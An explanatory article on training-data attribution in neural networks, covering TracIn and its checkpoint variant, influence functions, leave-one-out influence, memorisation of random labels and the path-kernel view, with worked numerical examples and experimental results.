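# Training-data attribution with TracIn and Feldman and Zhang's memorisation estimates

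## What it means for a training example to drive a prediction

Training-data attribution is the study of how particular training examples shape what a machine-learning model does. A neural network that labels photographs starts out as a set of random numbers, and whatever it can do later comes from its training images. For a given prediction, attribution methods score each training example by how much it helped or hurt. Engineers use the scores to find wrongly labelled data and to work out why a model makes a particular mistake. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, treats attribution as one branch of that research.

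Statisticians in the 1970s were already asking which data point was distorting a regression line, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the modern methods back to that work. Two papers from 2020 took up the question for deep networks. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which follows a single training run and credits each example with the changes in loss that it caused. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data and compared those trained with a given example to those trained without it.

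### What happens in one step of training

Pruthi and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, deer and truck. The network is a formula with somewhat under a million adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. It takes pixel values as input and outputs ten probabilities, one for each class.

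The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong the network is on one example. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a frog photograph that gets 0.9 for "frog" has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gets 0.05 has a loss of about 3. Training lowers the loss with the help of the *gradient*, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss on an example would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. Move every parameter a short way against its entry and the loss on that example falls. Writing θ for the parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, one step of *stochastic gradient descent* is

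θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(z, θ(old))

where ∇L is the gradient and η, the *learning rate*, sets the length of the step. "Stochastic" refers to the random order in which the examples come up.

In practice each step uses a *minibatch*, from a handful to a few thousand examples whose gradients the software averages. Pruthi and colleagues used minibatches of 1,000, so one pass through the training set, called an *epoch*, took 50 steps. They ran 270 epochs, or 13,500 steps. Each photograph therefore took part in 270 steps and supplied a thousandth of the averaged gradient each time. The learning rate reached 0.1 after a warm-up, and they then cut it tenfold three times. Training software also saves copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*, during the run, so a researcher can later compute the gradients at those points.

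A training example can affect a prediction only by changing the network's parameters, which are the same for every image. A step that lowers the loss on one frog photograph therefore also shifts the network's output on every other image, usually by very little and sometimes for the worse.

### Two questions that sound alike

Suppose a trained network labels a new photograph "frog", and we want to know how one training picture, of a green tree frog, contributed to that prediction. TracIn addresses the *historical* question of how the loss on the new photograph changed during the actual training run, over the 270 steps that used the tree frog picture. Feldman and Zhang estimate an answer to the *counterfactual* question of what the network would have predicted if that picture had never been in the training set.

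The answers can differ greatly. Suppose the training set contains a second, nearly identical photograph of the same tree frog. If either copy is removed, the network can still learn from the other, so the counterfactual effect of each is close to zero, although the pair together may be the whole reason the network gets the new photograph right. Pruthi and colleagues count this against the counterfactual approach. That seems too strong, because it depends on what the score is for. A near-zero score is correct and useful for deciding whether to delete one photograph, but useless for finding out where the network learned to recognise tree frogs.

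Hammoudeh and Lowd compare seven leading methods, five of which aim to estimate the effect of removing an example. TracIn is not one of those five. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that researchers should specify the quantity they want to estimate before they judge how well a method approximates it.

### Leave-one-out influence, and why nobody measures it directly

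The simplest precise version of the counterfactual question has a name, *leave-one-out influence*. Write S for the training set and θ(S) for the parameters that training on S produces. Then

influence of z on z′ = L(z′, θ(S without z)) − L(z′, θ(S))

A positive value means that removing z raises the loss on z′, so z was helping. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) treats this change in loss as the natural "ground truth" for attribution. One can also track the probability of a correct answer, as Feldman and Zhang do.

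When z and z′ are the same image, the result is the example's *self-influence*, which is how much worse the network would do on that image if it were trained only on the other 49,999. The network would do hardly any worse on an ordinary frog, but much worse on a frog mislabelled "truck", since no other image would lead it to that label. Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score is a self-influence of this kind.

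Computing all of this by brute force takes one training run on the full data and one more for each omitted example, or 50,001 runs for CIFAR-10. That is too many for most purposes, and reliable estimates would need even more, because training starts from random parameters and shuffles the data. Two runs on identical data therefore end in different networks that disagree on some images, and removing one photograph in 50,000 makes very little difference by comparison. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) cites evidence that this noise often hides the effect of removing a single example. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) separated the noise from the random starting parameters from the noise due to the make-up of the minibatches, and found that the minibatches contributed less on small image datasets. It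 also found that any one example has little effect when the dataset is large, which suggests that the problem does not go away with scale.

The remedy is to average over many runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes averaging over several retrainings, five in one case and more in another, as common practice in tests that remove whole groups of examples. Five is far too few for single examples. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so reducing it to σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs per omitted example, or n/σ² runs for a training set of n examples. Feldman and Zhang calculate that, for 50,000 examples, getting the error in a probability below 0.1 takes millions of training runs.

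Careful leave-one-out tests take many training runs, even on a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such tests for just 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a language model that is tiny by present standards. For each of 50 random seeds, the experimenters trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing from each, for a total of 2,550 runs. Within a seed, every run had the same starting parameters and data order. They removed the omitted example from its own minibatch, leaving seven examples instead of eight, so that later minibatches stayed the same.

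### The influence function

Around 1980, the statisticians R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg worked out a way to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. The method computes how the best parameters shift when the example's weight changes by a tiny amount, then extrapolates to full removal. They developed it for regression problems, one of which had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

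The derivation is short. Let R(θ) be the average loss over the n training examples and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give example z a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At θ̂ the gradient of R is zero, because θ̂ is a minimum, and the only pull on the parameters comes from the new term, ε∇L(z, θ̂). The new minimum lies where the slope of R exactly balances this pull. For a small move Δ away from θ̂, the slope of R is approximately HΔ, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Setting HΔ = −ε∇L(z, θ̂) gives

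Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z altogether means taking away its share of the average, so ε = −1/n. To get from the shift in parameters to the change in loss on z′, multiply by the gradient of that loss:

influence of z on z′ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The two gradients show which way each example pulls the parameters, and the inverse Hessian determines how far that pull moves them. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has curvature 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. A pull of size 1 moves the first parameter by 0.1 and the second by 10. Steep curvature means that moving the parameter would raise the loss on many other examples, so Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian term as the "resistance" of the rest of the training set.

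The inverse Hessian affects which training examples score as helpful or harmful. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then scored each training image's influence on a test image of a 7, with and without the inverse Hessian. Without it, every training 7 scored as helpful and every training 1 as harmful. With it, many of the harmful images were 7s drawn so differently from the test image that training on them made the model less sure of its prediction.

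They also used the method to debug a model trained on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital. They had removed 20 of the 24 children from the data so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the four training children had influence scores 30 to 40 times as high as the next most influential patient's.

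The Hessian for the CIFAR-10 classifier would have hundreds of billions of entries, so Koh and Liang avoid building it. They approximate the product of H⁻¹ with the gradient of z′ once for each prediction they want to explain. Each training example then requires one gradient and one multiplication.

The derivation is weakest in its first line, which assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss surface is bowl-shaped around it, so that H has a proper inverse. Both assumptions hold for logistic regression, where Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining. Deep networks satisfy neither, because people stop training them well short of any minimum and the loss surface curves downwards in some directions. The usual fix is *damping*, which adds a large enough constant to the diagonal of H that the resulting matrix has a proper inverse.

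Koh and Liang tested the damped version on a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, that had not converged. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured the "actual" changes by removing an example and training for another 30,000 steps from the final parameters, whereas leave-one-out influence is defined by training from scratch. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* warns that such a comparison may pick up the effect of the extra steps, especially when the network has not converged. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report a later finding by Juhan Bae and colleagues that on deep networks the influence function tracks a different quantity, roughly the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions close to what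 they were.

Pruthi and colleagues' objection is blunter: in modern deep learning, optimality "can rarely be relied upon". TracIn does without it.

### Networks fit labels that nothing else predicts

Self-influence matters because networks do not ignore labels that make no sense. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in a training set with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings as with the original labels. They did this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of nearly 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The accuracies below come from runs without any of the usual safeguards against overfitting.

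| Training data | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

With random labels, test accuracy is no better than guessing, but training accuracy is surprisingly high. No pattern connects the images to the labels, so the network can only have stored the labels one by one, and this took only a modest multiple of the normal training time. Even with two common safeguards switched on, the ImageNet network fitted 91% of the random labels. With true labels, the CIFAR-10 network reached 86% accuracy on new images without safeguards and 89% with them.

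A network can represent any labelling in principle, and training is not limited to finding simple ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training could reach only simple functions, random labels would have produced a high training error, but Zhang and colleagues found almost none.

Wholly random labels are artificial, but networks also fit ordinary labelling mistakes. Pruthi and colleagues gave a wrong label to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, choosing for each the wrong class that a trained network found most plausible. A network trained on this data reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set, so it must have fitted at least 96% of the false labels, even if all its remaining errors were on wrongly labelled images. Its test accuracy fell noticeably, from 93.4% to 87.0%, but it was still a good classifier.

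Feldman and Zhang point out that if the rest of the data does not predict a label, an algorithm can fit that label only by memorising it. Standard training does fit such labels. On the classical account of learning, a well-tuned learner should stop before it does so, because fitting an outlier or a mistake at best does nothing for accuracy on new data. Feldman and Zhang test an explanation of why fitting them might be useful.

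## TracIn, a sum of loss changes along the training run

TracIn needs neither a minimum nor a Hessian, because it only tracks how the loss changed during a training run that has already taken place. The network's loss on the frog photograph we want to explain is usually much lower at the end of the run than at the start. Pruthi and colleagues divide this difference among the training examples. They call the photograph the *test example*, even if it comes from the training set.

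### The ideal version, with one example per step

Suppose that each step of training uses a single example. Write θₜ for the parameters just before step t and θₜ₊₁ for the parameters just after it. The step lowers the loss on the test example z′ by L(z′, θₜ) − L(z′, θₜ₊₁), which is negative if the loss went up. The ideal influence of a training example z is the sum of these falls over the steps that used it:

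TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σ [ L(z′, θₜ) − L(z′, θₜ₊₁) ], over the steps t that used z

A positive total makes z a *proponent* of z′, and a negative total makes it an *opponent*. Koh and Liang had called such examples helpful and harmful. Pruthi and colleagues wanted more neutral words because a test example may itself be mislabelled, and lowering the loss on a wrong label isn't helpful.

Now add up the influences of all the training examples. Every step used exactly one example, so every step appears once in the grand total. The loss after step one enters with a minus sign and then again, as the loss before step two, with a plus sign, and so on down the run. Everything cancels except the two ends:

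sum of all influences on z′ = L(z′, θ(start)) − L(z′, θ(end))

This is the paper's only lemma, and it holds exactly. Leave-one-out influences don't have this property. Pruthi and colleagues compare the lemma to the fundamental theorem of calculus, which recovers the difference between a function's values at two points from its gradients along the path between them.

A model with one parameter is enough to check this by hand. It predicts wx, its loss is ½(wx − y)², w starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1. The test example is (x, y) = (1, 1), so its loss starts at 0.5. Step one uses an identical training example. The gradient is −1, so w rises to 0.1 and the test loss falls to 0.405. Step two uses (1, −1), the same input with the opposite label. The gradient is now 1.1, so w drops to −0.01 and the test loss rises to 0.510. The first training example is a proponent with a score of 0.095,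 and the second is an opponent with a score of −0.105. The scores sum to −0.010, which equals the starting test loss minus the final test loss.

### From loss changes to gradients

The ideal sum is rarely usable. It requires the loss on z′ after every step, so one must either choose the test example before training starts or save the parameters after each of the 13,500 steps of the CIFAR-10 run. The sum also applies only to runs that use one example per step.

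Pruthi and colleagues therefore approximate. If a step is small, the loss on z′ changes by roughly its gradient times the distance the parameters moved:

L(z′, θₜ₊₁) ≈ L(z′, θₜ) + ∇L(z′, θₜ) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In plain stochastic gradient descent, a step on z moves the parameters by −ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ), where ηₜ is the learning rate at that step. Put this in, and the fall in loss is approximately ηₜ ∇L(z′, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ). TracIn is the sum of these products:

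TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(z′, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ), over the steps t that used z

The product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′. In the one-parameter model, both gradients are −1 at step one, so the estimate is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. At step two, the test gradient is −0.9 and the training gradient is 1.1.

| Step | Training example | w after the step | True fall in test loss | First-order estimate |
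|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.100 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −0.01 | −0.105 | −0.099 |
| Total | | | −0.010 | 0.001 |

Each estimate is about 5% off and has the right sign, but their total has the wrong sign. Because the loss curves upwards and each estimate follows the tangent line, the estimates overstate the fall at step one and understate the rise at step two. These errors have the same sign and add up, while the two contributions nearly cancel. A learning rate ten times smaller makes each error about a hundred times smaller, but the total still has the wrong sign. The scores are therefore better for ranking examples than for explaining the whole change in loss.

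Pruthi and colleagues compared the estimate with the true change at every step on a real network, a handwritten-digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. Using 100 random test images, they found a correlation of 0.978. This high correlation does not rule out a bias like the one in the table, because errors in the same direction can leave a correlation almost unchanged. The comparison also measured the effect of each whole minibatch, not of individual examples.

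### Dividing up a minibatch

When a step uses a minibatch, only the change in test loss due to the whole batch is observable. If both examples of the one-parameter model are in a single minibatch at w = 0, their gradients of −1 and 1 average to zero, so neither w nor the test loss changes. Splitting that change equally gives each example a score of zero, although one pulled the model towards the right answer and the other pulled it away. Hammoudeh and Lowd reject the equal split for this reason.

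The first-order estimate suggests a better division. The batch gradient is an average of b gradients, so the estimated fall is a sum of b products, and Pruthi and colleagues give each example its own product:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ (ηₜ/b) ∇L(z′, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ), over the steps t whose minibatch contained z

The two examples now score 0.05 and −0.05. This way of dividing the loss change is a convention, though it seems right. Suppose we apply the two halves of the step one after the other. If (1, 1) goes first, it lowers the test loss by 0.049. If it goes second, it lowers the loss by 0.051, because the other example has already moved w to where the loss is steeper. The actual run applied both halves at once, so it gives us no reason to choose either order. The first-order formula ignores curvature, so its scores don't depend on the order. The division is therefore safe when steps are small and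 increasingly arbitrary as they get larger.

### TracInCP, the version people use

Even the first-order sum requires the parameters from every step. *TracInCP* makes do with the saved checkpoints. Given k checkpoints, with parameters θ₁ to θₖ, and with ηᵢ for the learning rate in the stretch of training that leads up to checkpoint i,

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ), over the checkpoints i = 1 to k

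The formula replaces the parameters at the moment when training used z with those at the next checkpoint. If the one-parameter model has a single checkpoint, at the end of its two steps, the scores are 0.102 and −0.100. Pruthi and colleagues also drop the division by the batch size b here, so the scores no longer add up to approximately the fall in loss. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) keeps the division. If the batch size is constant, both versions give the same ranking.

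Besides saving computation, TracInCP removes a chance effect of training order. If the one-parameter model had seen its two examples in the opposite order, the ideal score of (1, 1) would have been 0.115 instead of 0.095. The effect is stronger with copies. If the model is trained on (1, 1) twice in a row at a learning rate of 0.5, the first copy scores 0.375 and the second 0.094, because little loss remains after the first. In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) object that ideal TracIn gives more credit to whichever redundant example came first. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the scores of identical copies can differ by several orders of magnitude. TracInCP evaluates every example at the same parameters, so identical copies always get identical scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd regard it as the closer estimate of an example's average influence over many possible runs.

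TracInCP estimates how a step on z would have changed the loss at each checkpoint, whether or not training took such a step there. Pruthi and colleagues point out that one can therefore score an example that was never in the training set. This is useful, but it makes TracInCP less purely historical than the ideal version, which counts only the loss changes from steps that training took on z.

### When the assumptions fail

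Apart from its way of dividing minibatches, TracInCP makes four assumptions: steps are small, the optimiser is plain gradient descent, and, between checkpoints, each example is used once and the learning rate stays constant.

The error from ignoring curvature grows with the square of the step, so high learning rates can make the estimates inaccurate. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found the same dependence in a related method that also carries an example's effect forward through later steps. They measured the true effects by rerunning training with an example left out of one step. On a small digit classifier, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects rose from 0.21 to 0.79 as they cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001.

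Few training runs now use plain gradient descent. Many add *momentum*, which moves the parameters along a decaying sum of past gradients. With a decay factor of 0.9, an example's gradient has a weight of 1 in its own step, 0.9 in the next, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. These weights sum to 10, so nine-tenths of the example's direct effect comes in later steps, where TracIn's formula does not count it.

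*Adam*, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Parameters with small gradients then move about as far as parameters with large ones, which can reverse the sign of a TracIn score. Suppose that in a model with two parameters, a training example has the gradient (1, 0.01) and the test example has (0.1, −1). Their dot product is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, which makes the training example a proponent. If Adam evens out the training example's two entries so that the update points along (1, 1), the dot product becomes 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, which makes the training example a strong opponent.

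Pruthi and colleagues knew that the derivation has to change for other optimisers, but they expected the form of TracInCP to stay the same and applied it to a house-price model that they had trained with Adam. The sum ignores the rescaling that optimisers such as Adam perform, as *OptiSelect* (2026) points out. *OptiSelect* also describes the sum as exact for stochastic gradient descent, but the one-parameter model shows that it is only approximate.

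*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapts the sum to Adam in order to choose training data for language models. It keeps the gradient of the test example but replaces the gradient of the training example with the update that Adam would make on it, computed from the optimiser's saved running averages. It also divides each vector by its length, because short answers tend to have large gradients and would otherwise dominate the top of the ranking. Deng and colleagues found that accounting for the optimiser improved their own method's estimates for GPT-2, which they trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The rank correlation with the true effects was 0.43 when the method assumed plain gradient descent and 0.83 when it followed AdamW. These figures do not carry over to TracIn, which is a cruder method, but TracIn also assumes plain gradient descent.

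The condition that every example comes up once between checkpoints did not hold in Pruthi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. They used only every 30th epoch's checkpoint, so each image came up 30 times in between. Breaking the condition does little harm if all examples come up equally often, because every score is then too small by the same factor. It does harm when engineers show the network a rare class more often than others, or when a run ends before one full pass through the data, where TracInCP gives scores to examples that training never used. Pruthi and colleagues say they need the condition only for an approximate version of the lemma, and that the scores are useful without it.

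If the learning rate changes between checkpoints, no single weight is correct for that stretch of the run. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the learning rate dropped after epochs 90, 180 and 240, all multiples of 30, so it changed between checkpoints only during the warm-up at the start. Many schedules lower the learning rate slightly at every step. Xia and colleagues use the average over each epoch, which seems a reasonable fix. The exact weights may not matter much, at least for finding mislabelled images, where Pruthi and colleagues got similar results when they weighted all checkpoints equally.

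### Choosing checkpoints

Most of the information about what the network learned from each training example comes from the part of the run when the loss was falling. Pruthi and colleagues advise taking checkpoints where the loss falls steadily, and more of them where it falls fast. They advise against taking them at the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, or after training has settled, when there is little left to measure.

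For a classifier trained with cross-entropy loss, the gradient of an example scales with how far the predicted probabilities are from the label. If the network labels a frog photograph "frog" with probability 0.5, the gap is 0.5. By the end of training the probability may be 0.999, which makes the gap 500 times smaller. An image that strongly affected training early on can therefore have almost no gradient in the final model. A ranking of training examples from the final checkpoint alone depends heavily on the few examples the network still gets wrong and on tiny differences among the rest, which is why Pruthi and colleagues warn that it could be noisy.

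Pruthi and colleagues compared TracInCP with the full first-order sum over all steps on the digit classifier. A single checkpoint from the middle of the run matched the full sum better than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the match, and it improved more when they chose checkpoints where the loss was dropping quickly than when they spaced the same number evenly. On CIFAR-10, the mislabelled images near the top of the ranking included more deer and frogs with the epoch 30 checkpoint and more trucks with the epoch 150 checkpoint. They suggest that the network learns different classes at different times.

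Much later work ignores the advice. Isonuma and Titov (2024) say in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* that people often use only the last checkpoint, a variant known as GradDot, because handling several takes a lot of computing resources. The "TracIn" results in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) come from the final checkpoint alone. A poor result in such a comparison is evidence against GradDot but only weak evidence against a sum over well-chosen checkpoints.

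### Making the sum affordable

The full first-order sum on CIFAR-10 would take 13.5 million training gradients, one for each image in each epoch. TracInCP with nine checkpoints needs only 450,000. However, TracInCP takes more computation if the first-order sum uses the same few saved steps, because TracInCP scores the whole training set at each step, while the first-order sum scores only the images in that step's minibatch. Each gradient still has as many entries as the network has parameters, and several techniques reduce that number.

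The crudest shortcut is to use only some of the layers. For CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues took the gradient of the last layer alone. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that this can miss attacks in which someone plants malicious training examples. Some attacks are clearly visible in the last layer, while others on the same architecture and data are visible only in the first. They add that TracIn's developers later found that the last layer gave worse results. For language models, the developers switched to the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, and they compare gradients only for the words that the training text and the test text share.

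A *dense* layer, in which every output depends on every input, allows a shortcut that loses nothing. Such a layer computes y = Wx, where x is the list of its inputs and W a table of weights. Write δ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs y. The gradient with respect to the weight that joins input j to output i is simply δᵢ times xⱼ. The whole table of gradients is therefore the product of two lists, δxᵀ, which mathematicians call a *rank-one* matrix. The product of two such gradients, from two examples, comes apart:

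(δxᵀ) · (δ′x′ᵀ) = (δ · δ′)(x · x′)

For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces about two million multiplications with about three thousand. The right-hand side also shows that two examples influence each other strongly through this layer if their inputs to it are similar and the network makes similar or opposite errors on them. The score is negative when the errors are opposite.

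When the gradients are still too long to store, Pruthi and colleagues shrink them by *random projection*. They multiply each gradient by a random matrix G with d rows, where d is far smaller than the number of parameters. The entries of G are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so GᵀG equals the identity matrix on average, and (Gu) · (Gv) equals u · v on average for any two gradients u and v. For nearly orthogonal gradients, the typical error is the product of their lengths divided by the square root of d, so a larger d reduces the noise but takes more storage.

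For ImageNet, Pruthi and colleagues projected the last-layer gradients of ResNet-50, a standard image network, to 1,472 numbers at each of three checkpoints. At four bytes a number, the projections for all 1.28 million training images take up about 23 gigabytes, compared with some 31 terabytes for the full last-layer gradients. The typical error in the dot product of two gradients is about 2.6% of the product of their lengths. This error hardly affects the scores of the strongest proponents but can exceed those of weakly related images.

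Researchers have since applied the same method to language models. Xia and colleagues first use LoRA to train only a small set of added weights, so that the gradient is less than 2% of the size of the model. They then project the gradient to 8,192 numbers and store the results for reuse on new target tasks. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) uses scores of this kind to match candidate training data to the examples a model should do well on.

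When there are many predictions to explain, it saves time to write the TracInCP sum as a single dot product of two long vectors. The training example's vector joins its stored gradients from all k checkpoints end to end, each scaled by that checkpoint's learning rate. The test example's vector is built the same way, without the scaling. The strongest proponents are the training examples whose vectors have the largest product with the test vector, and existing software for approximate nearest-neighbour search can find them without going through every stored vector. Each new prediction then requires computing only k gradients and running one search. The rank-one shortcut can't be used directly here, because it stores two short lists per example and the search requires a single vector. Pruthi and colleagues therefore project the two lists with separate random matrices, each down to √d numbers,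 and multiply every number in one result by every number in the other to get one vector of length d.

### The same sum as a kernel machine

A few months after TracIn appeared, Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, drew a much larger conclusion from nearly the same sum. A *kernel machine* keeps its training examples and makes predictions by comparing a new input with each of them. Its output on an input x is

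b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), over the training examples i

where K, the *kernel*, measures how similar two inputs are, aᵢ is the weight of example i and b is a constant.

Write f(x) for the output of a network, and L′ᵢ for the rate at which the loss on example i changes with the network's output on it. If the learning rate is infinitesimally small, gradient descent changes the output on x at the rate

−Σ L′ᵢ ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ), over the training examples i

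Adding this up over training gives the final output as the initial output plus one term for each training example. By the chain rule, an example's loss gradient is L′ times its output gradient, so TracIn's products contain the same ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ), whereas Domingos divides up the output and Pruthi and colleagues the loss. In the one-parameter model, the training examples contribute 0.10 and −0.11 to the output, which add up exactly to the final output of −0.01 because the output is linear in w and only the loss is curved.

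Domingos defines the *path kernel* as the total of ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ) over the path the parameters took during training. By this measure, two inputs are similar if training moved the network's outputs on them together, even if the inputs look different. He concludes that the weights of a deep network are a "superposition of the training examples", and doubts that deep learning discovers new representations of its data.

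The small-step assumption is one weak point. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) found that real training steps depart from the smooth path enough to cause significant error, though Domingos thinks that practical learning rates are usually low enough. They correct for this by holding the training gradient fixed during each step, as gradient descent does, and averaging the test gradient along the line from the old parameters to the new ones. The same method corrects TracIn's estimates in the one-parameter model. At step one the test gradient goes from −1 to −0.9 and averages −0.95, and 0.1 × 0.95 gives the true fall of 0.095. At step two the average is −0.955, and multiplying it by 1.1 and 0.1 gives the true value of −0.105. On a large network, the method requires computing the test gradient at several points within every step,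 so it is not a practical substitute for TracInCP.

It is also doubtful whether the result is a kernel machine. To pull the path kernel out of each term, Domingos multiplies and divides by it, which turns aᵢ into an average of −L′ᵢ weighted by the gradient products with x. This makes aᵢ depend on the input x, whereas the coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine are the same for every input. Domingos concedes this in a remark. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) leaves open whether such models belong to a wider class than kernel machines. Bell and colleagues treat the general result as a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step. For classifiers with the usual loss, they recover a single kernel by taking log-probabilities as the output, which keeps L′ᵢ constant throughout training.

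The more damaging reply is that the kernel depends on the training path. An ordinary kernel is a similarity measure chosen before training, but the path kernel can only be computed afterwards, because it consists of gradients at parameters that all the training examples produced together. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the theorem to minibatches, momentum and Adam at ordinary learning rates, for the average output over random minibatches and with an error proportional to the learning rate. The kernel still depends on the path in all these versions. They also cite evidence that real networks clearly outperform machines with fixed kernels, which suggests that much of what a network learns goes into changing the kernel. If so, the theorem is a valid way to account for a network's output, but it gives little support to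 the claim that deep networks learn no new representations.

Because TracIn scores depend on the training path, subtracting one example's term from the sum does not give the loss of a network trained without that example. That network would have followed a different path, which would have changed the terms of all the other examples.

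## Which examples TracIn ranks highest

Pruthi and colleagues tested how many deliberately mislabelled images TracIn could find in the version of CIFAR-10 described earlier, where 5,000 of the 50,000 images have wrong labels. They trained ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer image network, on these labels, computed every image's self-influence and sorted the images from highest to lowest. Mislabelled images should come near the top because no other image helps the model learn their wrong labels.

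TracIn placed more than 80% of the switched labels in the first 20% of its ranking. Those 10,000 images included over 4,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in a random selection of the same size. Influence functions and *representer points* each found fewer than 2,500 in their first 10,000 images. The representer method retrains the last layer with a penalty on large weights, then writes the network's output as a weighted sum over the training examples. Correcting the errors in any given share of the ranking also raised test accuracy most with TracIn's ranking.

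All three methods used only the last layer. The Hessian of the whole network required too much computation, so Pruthi and colleagues treated the earlier layers as fixed and inverted the Hessian of the last one. The test therefore doesn't show how well influence functions would work on a whole network. TracIn also used nine checkpoints, while the other two methods used only the network from the end of training, when it had fitted nearly all the false labels and the gradients for those examples had shrunk. Some of TracIn's lead may come from its use of earlier checkpoints.

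A smaller network, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST with labels switched in the same way, made it possible to use all the parameters. TracIn again found more of the switched labels than the other two methods. The full first-order sum found them slightly faster than TracInCP, which fits the earlier checks, where extra checkpoints brought TracInCP closer to the full sum. However, at the end of training, the network's predictions still differed from about a tenth of its training labels. If those were mostly the switched labels, sorting the images by loss would have found them too.

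### Why finding errors is not enough

Setting z′ = z in the TracInCP formula gives the score behind these rankings:

TracInCP(z, z) = Σ ηᵢ ‖∇L(z, θᵢ)‖², over the checkpoints i = 1 to k

The double bars stand for the length of the gradient. The formula does not use the gradient's direction, so the mislabelling test cannot show whether TracIn correctly identifies which images help or hurt the model's predictions on other images.

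In the last layer, the gradient's squared length is ‖δ‖²‖x‖², where x is the layer's input and δ is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. If the network gives a correctly labelled frog 0.9 for "frog" and 0.1 for "deer", ‖δ‖² is 0.02. If it gives a frog mislabelled "truck" 0.05 for "truck" and 0.95 for "frog", ‖δ‖² is about 1.8, or 90 times as large. Ranking images by how wrong the network was about them during training might therefore have found mislabelled images nearly as well. Pruthi and colleagues mention in a footnote that other ways of finding mislabelled data may not need the notion of influence, but they did not compare TracIn with a plain ranking by loss.

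Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), two of whom had also worked on TracIn, preferred a deletion test in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*. They removed a test example's strongest proponents from the training set, retrained the model several times and measured how far its prediction for the correct class fell. Removing the strongest opponents should make that prediction rise. The deletion test is much closer to what people usually mean by influence, but it takes a lot of computation because each test example needs its own retrained models.

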